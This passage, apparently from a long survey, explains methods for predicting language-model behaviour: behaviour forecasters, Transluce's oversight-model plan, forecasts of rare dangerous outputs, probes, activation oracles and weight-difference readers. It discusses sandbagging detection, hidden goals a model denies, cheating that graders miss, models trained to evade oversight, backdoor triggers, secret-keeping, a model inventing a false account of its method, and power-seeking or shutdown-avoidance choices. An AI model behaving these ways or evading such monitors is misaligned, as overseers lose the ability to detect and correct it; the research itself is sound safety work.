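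A large error in such a prediction can reveal a faulty task. The predictor rated one software task as about average in difficulty for its benchmark, but agents succeeded in only 9% of attempts. An audit by OpenAI had found that the task's description left out necessary information.

Predicting an agent's overall success rate seems to be easier. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) describes a method that measures the probability that each of 100 language models assigns to the actions in 500 recorded runs, then predicts a model's success rate from the results of similar models. In the environment the runs came from, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with actual success rates, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size.

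Knowing how difficult a task is can help people decide which model to use or whether to attempt the task, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out. But the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and a prediction based on the task alone is the same for both runs.

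## Predictors trained on a language model's own runs

An assessor predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly. Users may also want to know whether the language model would give the same answer again, which part of the prompt the answer depends on, or whether the model would ever help someone make a weapon. Researchers can study these questions without an answer key by running the language model many times, recording what it does and training a metamodel on the records.

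### Forecasting from one transcript

Levy and colleagues call their metamodels behaviour forecasters. Each takes one transcript as input, including the prompt, reasoning and answer. One kind predicts the chance that a rerun would give the same answer, and the other predicts how much deleting each part of the prompt would reduce that chance.

To get labels for the first kind, the researchers ran the language model ten times on each prompt. If *c* of the *n* usable runs gave the same answer as the run in the transcript, counting that run itself, the label is

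$$\frac{c-1}{n-1}$$

Suppose seven of ten runs answer "true" and three answer "false". A transcript that ends in "true" gets a label of 6/9, or 0.67, and one that ends in "false" gets 2/9, or 0.22.

For the second kind, they also ran the language model ten times on every altered prompt. If a share *q* of the original runs gave the answer, and a share *q*₋ₛ still gave it after the deletion of part *s*, the label is

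$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{q - q_{-s}}{q}\right)$$

If nine of ten runs answer "true" with the full prompt and three of ten do so without one sentence, that sentence's label is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or 0.67. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least 70% of the runs agreed, to limit the effect of chance. Some noise remains, because even when a sentence makes no difference, eight of ten runs can easily match with it and six without it, which gives a label of 0.25.

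Labelling takes a lot of computation. A prompt with 14 removable parts needs 150 runs. But the forecaster needs the labels only for training. Afterwards, it predicts in a single pass over an existing transcript.

Each forecaster starts as a copy of the language model it is meant to predict, with a small network added to turn its activations into a prediction. The researchers then train the copy and the added network together. For deletions, they repeat the prompt after the answer, because a language model's activations at each word depend only on that word and the ones before it. The forecaster's activations at the repeated prompt can therefore reflect the reasoning and the answer, which its activations at the original prompt cannot.

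Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for two small language models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. The prompts came from three datasets. The task in FEVEROUS is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, and the task in RuleTaker is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. TreeCut consists of maths word problems, some of them unanswerable. Qwen's transcripts on TreeCut were too long to use.

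The researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them for the same predictions. They also tried a simple signal from inside the original model for each task. For reruns, this was the probability it had given to the words of its final answer. For deletions, it was the attention to each part of the prompt, a measure of how strongly the network draws on it while writing the answer. The table shows the rank correlations between predictions and labels:

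| | Reruns, Qwen | Deletions, Qwen | Reruns, OLMo | Deletions, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.731 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.267 | 0.522 | 0.308 | 0.690 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.224 | 0.417 | 0.305 | 0.672 |
| Simple signal | 0.206 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

The forecasters were far ahead on reruns, but on OLMo's deletions they led Claude by only 0.04, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.07. They used less than a ten-thousandth of the frontier models' estimated computing per prediction, so even if they only tied, they would be useful to someone with a very large number of transcripts to check.

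The results for reruns also differed greatly between datasets. For OLMo, the correlations were:

| | FEVEROUS | RuleTaker | TreeCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour forecaster | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.140 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.069 | −0.043 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.537 | 0.245 | 0.058 |

Claude was slightly better than the forecaster on FEVEROUS, and no method did well on TreeCut. The forecaster's clearest advantage was on RuleTaker's artificial logic puzzles.

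A rank correlation, like an AUC, doesn't measure calibration, so a system that passes a case to a person whenever the prediction falls below 0.8 would first need a separate calibration check.

### Does the reasoning help?

Levy and colleagues conclude that a transcript contains more information about future behaviour than a reader can get from it by treating it as ordinary English. To find out what the forecasters rely on, they trained several reduced versions for OLMo:

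| Version | Reruns | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Full forecaster | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Without the reasoning | 0.316 | 0.714 |
| Prompt only | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Random starting weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Only the added network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

The reasoning clearly matters for reruns but hardly matters for deletions. The paper states that removing the reasoning hurts both tasks substantially, but the correlation for deletions fell by only 0.009. Leaving out the second copy of the prompt lowered that correlation much more, to 0.578, even with the reasoning still included.

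The deletion forecaster therefore seems to work mostly from the prompt and the answer, which is plausible for questions like these. If a claim is about a city's population and the answer is that the evidence supports the claim, the sentence that gives the population is probably the one that matters, regardless of the reasoning.

The prompt-only forecaster for reruns resembles an assessor, but predicts consistency instead of correctness. Its correlation of 0.348 is slightly higher than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude, which saw the whole transcript. So some of the full forecaster's advantage must come from training on thousands of labelled examples of OLMo's behaviour, which the frontier models never had. Giving those models some labelled examples would be a fairer test of how much they can get from the reasoning.

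Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as the one between 0.316 and 0.348, may be due to chance.

### Moving to new questions

The researchers also trained OLMo's forecasters on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, first as they were and then after fine-tuning on the third dataset:

| New dataset | Reruns, before | Reruns, after | Deletions, before | Deletions, after |
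|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.242 | 0.539 | 0.368 | 0.641 |
| RuleTaker | 0.005 | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| TreeCut | 0.118 | 0.193 | 0.650 | 0.846 |

Without fine-tuning, the rerun forecaster did no better than guessing on RuleTaker. The deletion forecaster did better, perhaps because the link between a piece of evidence and an answer is similar in all three datasets. Fine-tuning helped in every case, but it used the new dataset's own training examples, so forecasting a new type of question still requires labeling many new runs.

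Forecasters did better when the test data differed less from their training data. Those trained on the other parts of FEVEROUS still outperformed both frontier models on its numerical claims, with correlations of 0.311 for reruns and 0.565 for deletions.

Starting from the deletion forecaster also helped with a related task, which was to predict how likely the language model would have been to answer differently if the prompt had not included a hint suggesting an answer. A forecaster that started from the deletion forecaster reached a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.73 for one trained on this task alone and 0.77 for Claude. The small lead over Claude is uncertain because the test transcripts came from only 122 questions.

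### A plan for one general predictor

Each of these forecasters predicts one kind of behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to train a single model that can answer many different questions about another model. Steinhardt described the plan in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026). He proposes to train this oversight model on the records of a very large number of experiments on the other model, which he calls the subject model.

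Every experiment is a Python program. It can prompt the subject model, fine-tune it, or read and change its activations, and it prints the results. One of Steinhardt's examples looks for sandbagging, which means doing worse on purpose in a test:

1. Take a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding tasks.
2. Have a language model write 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. Run the subject model on each task twice, once with a line at the top announcing a safety evaluation.
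4. Have another language model grade the skill of every answer from 0 to 10.
5. Print whether the average grade was more than 1.5 points lower with the announcement.
6. Print the description from step 1.

Running the program reveals whether one type of task leads to sandbagging, but people who oversee an AI system usually want to know which types of task lead to it. The oversight model can learn to answer this question because the program prints the result before the description. A language model learns to predict each piece of text from the text before it, so this order makes the oversight model learn to predict the cause from its effect. If the description came first, the model would learn to predict the result from the description instead.

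This is Bayesian inference, which a small invented example can illustrate. Suppose the training data contains 10,000 records from this program:

| Type of task | Records | Records that show sandbagging | Share of all sandbagging records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6,000 | 150 | 30% |
| Essays | 3,000 | 50 | 10% |
| Chemistry | 1,000 | 300 | 60% |

Before any result, the best prediction is a 10% probability that the description is "chemistry". After a printed result that shows sandbagging, the probability is 60%. A user who wants to find sandbagging can therefore write that result into a new record, let the oversight model complete it, and run the program on the descriptions it produces. Simple counting would be enough for three types of task, but the hope is that a neural network trained on many programs will also predict well for descriptions and programs outside its training data.

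The prediction depends on which inputs the experimenters chose. If the data contained only 100 chemistry records, 30 of which showed sandbagging, the 60% would drop to 13%, although the subject model would behave as before. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural choice of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be wrong, because it comes from running the programs. The data correctly records what the programs print, but that output can still be misleading. If the grading model scores long answers higher and the subject model happens to write shorter ones after the announcement, the program will report sandbagging where there is none. The plan partly guards against this by letting users run the program themselves and read the individual answers.

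Steinhardt's more ambitious hypothesis is that every well-defined question about overseeing a model can take this form. He supports it with worked examples, such as a program that looks for goals the subject model pursues but denies having, and one that looks for fine-tuning data with unintended effects. The examples show that the form is flexible, but they can't establish that it covers every question.

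### Targets, stages and progress so far

Transluce wants a language model to turn experiments described in machine-learning papers into programs. Steinhardt estimates that there are at least 10,000 suitable papers with about ten experiments each, which would give 100,000 programs. Running each program on about 10,000 inputs would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The sandbagging program alone runs the subject model 40 times per input, so 10,000 inputs would take 400,000 runs, plus grading.

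The plan approaches this scale in stages, with a sign of success for each:

| Stage | Training records | Parameters | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single tasks | About 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion | Predictions improve steadily, and easy tasks start to succeed |
| 2. About 100 tasks at once | About 100,000 | 8 to 30 billion | Training on many tasks helps with each one |
| 3. No fine-tuning for each task | 1 to 10 million | 30 to 100 billion | The model beats simple baselines, then the stage 1 models |
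| 4. Reinforcement learning on one type of task | Not stated | Not stated | The model comes close to an evolutionary search with the same computing |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on many types | Not stated | Not stated | Broad training beats training on one type |

Even by the end of stage 3, training would have used only 1% of the planned records. After stage 5, further training would teach the model to take a question in ordinary language and return a program, suitable inputs and the results.

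This is still a plan, and Steinhardt expects many details to change. Transluce's list of publications, *Research*, includes three later reports that match parts of the plan: *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* and *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* from August 2026, and *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* from November. Their titles suggest work on individual tasks, as in stage 1. The list includes no report of a general oversight model.

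A commenter on *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, Transluce's earlier agenda from January 2026, welcomes the approach but asks how to train an oversight model once the right answers are hard to verify. A subject model might cheat on a programming task so cleverly that expert programmers don't notice. A grading model could easily miss it too, and the record would then describe the cheating as honest work. The commenter also asks how well the methods would work if developers optimised a subject model against them. Training the subject model until the oversight model found no more problems might only teach it to behave in ways the oversight model can't predict.

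### Why ordinary samples miss rare behaviour

Suppose a language model does something dangerous on one query in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including a case. If the sample includes none, a metamodel fitted to it has no example to learn from and can get a perfect score on it by always predicting that nothing dangerous will happen. With a million queries a day, the behaviour would occur about ten times daily.

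Running each prompt several times helps only a little. If a prompt leads to the behaviour in 1% of runs, ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

Transluce expects its oversight model to have this problem too. After the first three stages, the model should be able to suggest plausible prompts, but a behaviour that developers have trained a subject model to avoid may appear only after a very precise one. In stages 4 and 5, the oversight model therefore gets several attempts, with feedback on each. It proposes a distribution *q* over prompts *x* and responses *y*, and its reward is

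$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\left[\log p_0(x) + \log p_S(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y) + \lambda J(x,y)\right]$$

The first term is higher for natural prompts, and the second is higher for responses the subject model is likely to give. The third rewards variety. *J* is a grading model's verdict on whether the response shows the behaviour, and λ sets the weight of that verdict.

Steinhardt illustrates the reward with an imagined search for prompts that make a subject model spontaneously switch languages mid-answer. Asking for an answer half in Spanish gets little reward, because a switch on request isn't spontaneous. Asking how the Portuguese word "saudade" differs from missing someone gets more, because slipping into Portuguese is a natural way to answer it.

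Such a search can prove that a behaviour is possible, but the prompts it finds may be so unusual that no user will write them. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also needs to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk from a sample in which the behaviour may never have occurred. They use the fact that a query the language model nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of success, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that works one time in 1,000 and one that works one time in a billion will probably both fail on a single try, but their elicitation probabilities are very different.

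If the dangerous output is one specific sentence, a developer can calculate its probability without waiting for it to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the language model gives to each successive word. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the sample.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
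3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share *S* of queries in the sample that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. To forecast the highest probability among *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score.

The last step gives

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p(n) = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi(n)}\right)$$

where *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. This is a metamodel whose only input is the number of queries.

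The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. The probability that a Gumbel variable exceeds a high value ψ is

$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

where μ and β set its position and width. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in ψ. Extreme value theory also allows two other families of distribution, so the Gumbel is an assumption that the forecasts have to justify.

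Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and fits a line with *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −14.28. The forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 |

The riskiest query in the test would work about one time in 10,000, so the developer would almost certainly never have seen a success. But the line predicts that 100,000 queries would include one that works one time in ten. It therefore also predicts that about one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1.

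Many small risks can also add up. The chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds, with one run each, is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance, the total is 63%, even though every single query looks harmless.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and made forecasts for much larger numbers. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so that an error of 1 means a factor of 10:

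| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one success | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The researchers also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

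Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they can lead a developer to believe that a model is safe. Forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time with the line and 72% of the time with the normal distribution.

The probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of the danger, since a language model can give the same help in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about when it would exceed one half. This is better evidence that the method works on realistic behaviour, but it required about a million sampled answers.

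The researchers also tried the method on misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a user's messages, and measured how each affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to multiple-choice questions. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average absolute error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the normal distribution. Developers most need a forecast when no system prompt in the sample has made the misaligned answer the likelier one, and in those cases the advantage was small, with errors of 0.14 against 0.18. A model may also choose differently in a long task than on a short test question.

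A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the sample. Averaging the forecasts from many samples halved the error in the predicted share of dangerous queries, but a developer with only one sample can't do this.

The formula also always predicts that some query will almost certainly succeed if the number of queries is large enough, so its forecast would then be far too high if a safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 1%. In an experiment on choosing between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

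None of the tests went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the sample, while popular language models receive billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but checking would require generating that many queries. They also drew the sample and the larger set from the same distribution. An attacker who changes tactics after every refusal sends queries from a different distribution, so the ten riskiest queries in the old sample may be a poor guide to the attacker's queries.

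## Predictors that read activations or weights

Someone with access to a language model's activations can sometimes predict what it will do before it writes any text, whereas a behaviour forecaster needs a finished transcript.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes to cut short the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer:

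1. Run Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on many prompts and record what it eventually does, such as choosing option B after a few sentences of reasoning.
2. For each prompt, save the activations from layer 18 of 32 at the last word fragment of the prompt. At that point the model has read everything and written nothing.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the eventual behaviour from those activations.
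4. On separate validation prompts, find the lowest confidence threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions are right.

If the probe's confidence on a new prompt is above the threshold, the system returns the probe's prediction. Otherwise, the language model writes out its reasoning as usual. Suppose the confidence exceeds 0.8 on 400 of 1,000 validation prompts, and the probe is right on 360 of those 400 (90%). A threshold of 0.8 then meets the target.

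The 90% is closer to a target than a guarantee. Ashok and May treat it as a guarantee from conformal prediction, but that guarantee covers all inputs together, while in step 4 they look only at the confident predictions and choose the threshold because it did well on the validation prompts.

On 27 text-classification datasets, the method cut computation by 65% on average, though by only 5% on the worst one. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.34 percentage points, and on average it rose slightly. The probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions that the model got wrong, so the probe's mistakes did little harm and sometimes helped. On multiple-choice and sentiment datasets that the probe had not trained on, the method cut computation by 81%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. A language model can also answer such questions directly, so some of the reduction may be possible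 only because these tasks didn't need written reasoning.

Probes can also give early warnings. On a mix of malicious and harmless requests, they made a confident prediction for 83% of prompts about whether the model would refuse, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. Predicting whether an answer would follow a required JSON format was harder. The probes made no confident predictions on one of three datasets, and only 84% of their confident predictions on another were right.

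They were almost useless for predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. If a model treats a false claim as true, its activations may contain no sign of the error.

### Language models that read activations

Each probe predicts one property. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) gave the activations to a second language model that can answer many different questions. They built on work by Langosco and colleagues. In this line of research, a "meta-model" is a model that takes another model's internals as input.

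A language model turns each word fragment of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. Costarelli and colleagues put placeholders in the prompt of phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and replaced the placeholders' numbers with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They used example conversations to make Llama behave in various ways, such as writing negative film reviews, and trained phi-2 to answer yes/no questions about this behaviour. Then they asked phi-2 whether Llama was lying, which it had not been trained to detect.

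After training on sentiment alone, phi-2 was right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the training also covered emotions and languages, it did barely better than guessing. These figures are averages of only two runs. The paper claims that meta-models generalise better than probes, but reports no results for probes.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on far more varied data. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the original model. The researchers leave the copy's weights as they are and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added on top. The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, one placeholder per activation, and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers change the oracle's own activation *h* to

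$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where *v* is the activation from the original model and the bars stand for length. The scaling gives *v* the same length as *h*, so activations from any layer enter with the same strength.

The roughly one million training examples were of three kinds:

| Question to the oracle | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|
| What instructions is the assistant following? | The system prompt |
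| Is this review positive? (and similar yes/no questions) | Existing labelled texts |
| Which word fragments came just before or after these? | The text itself |

About 600,000 examples were of the last kind, which needs no human labels. So most labels are facts about a text that the original model read, and few are about what the model would do next.

The tests were quite different. In one, the original models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for the person's favourite food and similar facts. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models, against 5% for an untrained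 copy. It was right 35% of the time for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

So the oracles recovered some information that was in the weights but not in the prompt. They were still wrong most of the time on both tests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle will usually answer even when its confidence is low.

### Prediction through a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no record of which activations it depended on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, a paper from Transluce, force the prediction through a short list that people can inspect. An encoder first turns each activation *a* into

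$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\right)$$

The part in brackets gives a score to each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the last table of weights, *W*emb, turns the remaining scores back into a form that a language model can take as input. A decoder, another adapted copy of the original model, receives only this result and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so the concepts it selects have to be useful for many questions.

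Huang and colleagues trained both parts on web text, in passages of 48 tokens. The original model, again Llama 3.1 8B, read the first 32 tokens. The encoder received its activations at tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder had to predict the last 16 tokens. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether they are married. They based the labels for these questions on Llama's behaviour, using only conversations in which its answers to several questions revealed the same assumption.

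The decoder was trained on 78 user attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. With enough web text, it did about as well as a version that read all the activations, so the short list of concepts lost little information relevant to this test. The relevant concepts don't always name the attribute directly. For one male user, they were descriptions of the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

The 16-concept limit did hurt the decoder's performance on harder questions. The researchers asked Llama for large prime numbers that it couldn't recall, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, Llama usually made up a clever method. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often than Llama did, but it did best without the limit. The limit mattered less in a test where the researchers added the activation pattern for a concept, such as oceans,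 while Llama read the message "Hi." After enough training, the decoder named the added concept as often with the limit as without it, and far more often than Llama did.

The list also helps check surprising answers. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what else Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error, which is stronger evidence because it changes the behaviour. In another test, the decoder often said that Llama refused harmful requests because of legal liability, and a matching concept was active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's description begins with full stops, so it may be active on many kinds of prompts. Counting how often it appears for harmless requests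 would settle this.

### Guessing from the visible text

Activations contain a lot of information about the words that produced them. A predictor that reads activations can therefore reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Suppose a model writes about modular arithmetic, then "Wait", and an oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. The oracle may only have recovered the words before "Wait", which anyone could read. The oracle is also a language model with its own knowledge, so it may answer correctly without using the activations.

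Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for both shortcuts using six sets of common facts from earlier evaluations, such as the currency of a country. A model trained to read Llama's activations averaged 64% accuracy, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. They then trained a third model to reconstruct the text from the activations. The ordinary copy again averaged 64% when given these imperfect reconstructions, so high scores on these facts aren't evidence that a reader has found anything beyond the text.

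A better test uses facts that only the original model has learned, so Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues devised the test with invented people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. When the foods, countries and games were invented too, the trained reader got every question wrong. The researchers also tried the reverse, where the reader had learned about the people but the original model had not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but this one still gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

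Another control keeps the words the same and changes the problem the model is working on. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. One version might give a swimming pool's dimensions as 25 by 10 metres, and the other only its area. They took a neutral phrase, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on the complete problem, spliced it into the reasoning on the incomplete one, and gave the oracle the activations at that phrase. The oracle's answer on whether information was missing was the same for both problems in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

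On topics that Chinese models are trained to censor, the oracle answered at least as well without activations as with them, so its answers must have come from its own knowledge. About half of its answers to questions about a model's reasoning were too vague to check. For a problem about melting ice cubes, it answered that the model was thinking about eggs laid by hens.

The oracle did detect a faint "pirate" pattern that the researchers had added to a model's activations, before the text visibly changed. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret may leave a similar constant trace, which could explain why oracles did better in Karvonen and colleagues' tests than on ordinary reasoning.

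### Better questions for oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to discourage text inversion. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also trained on the model's own writing instead of web text, read five layers at once and injected the activations more strongly.

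On Bauer and colleagues' new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, more than any other single change. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal but found the answers much less vague. Oracles still often invent details, and further training on narrow tasks didn't make them better than simple probes.

One remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time in the researchers' set-up. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94% of the accepted answers were right, but they discarded four fifths of the cases.

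Bauer and colleagues also argue that some of the earlier tests were too harsh, because oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, this gave an accuracy of 0.50. But the probability of "yes" was usually higher in the sycophantic cases, and the AUC was 0.83, so the problem was again calibration rather than discrimination. The bias towards "no" may not explain Jakkli and colleagues' poor result on sycophancy, because they reported an AUC (0.55 to 0.60), which the bias wouldn't have affected unless they calculated it from bare yes/no answers.

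The number of activations also matters. Asked why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle received an average grade of 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second grade is still low, but it is higher than the original model's when asked the same question with the full text.

### Reading changes in weights

Activations depend on the prompt, so they may not reveal a behaviour that the prompt doesn't trigger. Weights contain everything the model has learned. Costarelli and colleagues cite work by Schürholt and colleagues, who trained a network to compress the weights of many models and used the compressed weights to infer how those models behave.

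A language model has billions of weights, too many to put in a prompt. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, therefore get the changed model to describe its own change, with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of a language model, each on a different topic. A copy might mention basketball whenever a message starts with a certain code, and otherwise behave normally.
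2. Train a single adapter that makes any of these copies name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"
3. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask the same question.

If *Mᵢ* is a fine-tuned copy, *yᵢ* its topic and *q* the question, step 2 looks for the adapter *A* that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i + A}(y_i \mid q)$$

The adapter is the same for every copy, so it can't work by storing one answer. The right topic has to come from the differences between the copies' weights.

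Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. Another language model graded how similar each answer was to the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. The adapter scored 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the copies directly and 1.38 for guessing the topic from their replies to 20 ordinary questions. It did about as well as someone who knew the secret code and could use it in all 20 questions. It also scored above 4.5 when an invisible character replaced the code, although no copy in the training set had such a trigger.

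Text inversion can't explain this result, since the question is the same for every copy. But the adapter names only the topic, so a developer would learn that a model has a hidden behaviour to do with basketball, but not what triggers it. An adapter trained to name topics was also essentially useless at summarising news stories that a model had learned, and one trained to summarise the stories was essentially useless at naming topics. So an adapter works only if its user already knows roughly what kind of change to look for.

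### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Goel and colleagues have the changed model report on itself, and most oracles are copies of the model they read. Both choices make sense if a model can predict itself better than other models can, an advantage researchers call privileged access.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, looked for such an advantage in behaviour alone. They asked language models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their continuation of "Early in 1931, the". A model that would continue with "Kingdom of Nejd" should predict "i". The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points better than GPT-4o predicted it,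 although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

One possible reason a model predicts itself better than an outsider does is that it can partly compute its answer internally and then work out the property, while an outsider has to do this with different weights. Levy and colleagues' forecasters also did better when they started as a copy of the original model than with random weights, though a copy of another trained model might have helped as much. Binder and colleagues didn't test how models predict themselves internally. Their models failed to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and accuracy was modest even on short ones. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 33% to 49% after training.

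Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether the advantage extends to a model's internals. In their main task, a model describes which inputs activate a given pattern. If the pattern is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". They scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the real activations, where 100 is a perfect correlation. For ordinary activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of the same model scored 50, Qwen3-8B scored 21 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 13.

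Part of this advantage seems to come from format, because two models can represent the same thing with different numbers. A trained translation from the small Llama's activations to the large one's raised the large model's score from 13 to 34. On a simpler set of patterns, it brought the large model level with the small Llama.

The researchers also trained models to predict the effect of replacing some activations with those from a different sentence. Llama's predictions exactly matched its own new output 49% of the time, while Qwen's matched Llama's output 42% of the time. Llama still scored 45% without receiving the replacement activations, so most of its success came from the text and information already in the model.

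The last task gives the clearest contrary result. The models had to predict whether and how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right:

| Model whose answers change | Llama predicts | Qwen predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 62.7% |

Each predictor did better on itself than on the other model. This can't be just because one model is easier to predict, since the easier model differs between the two predictors. But Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Training slightly lowered Llama's score on itself, which had been 21.0%. The advantage from privileged access, where it exists, can be much smaller than the difference in ability between two predictors.

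### Do explanations follow later changes in behaviour?

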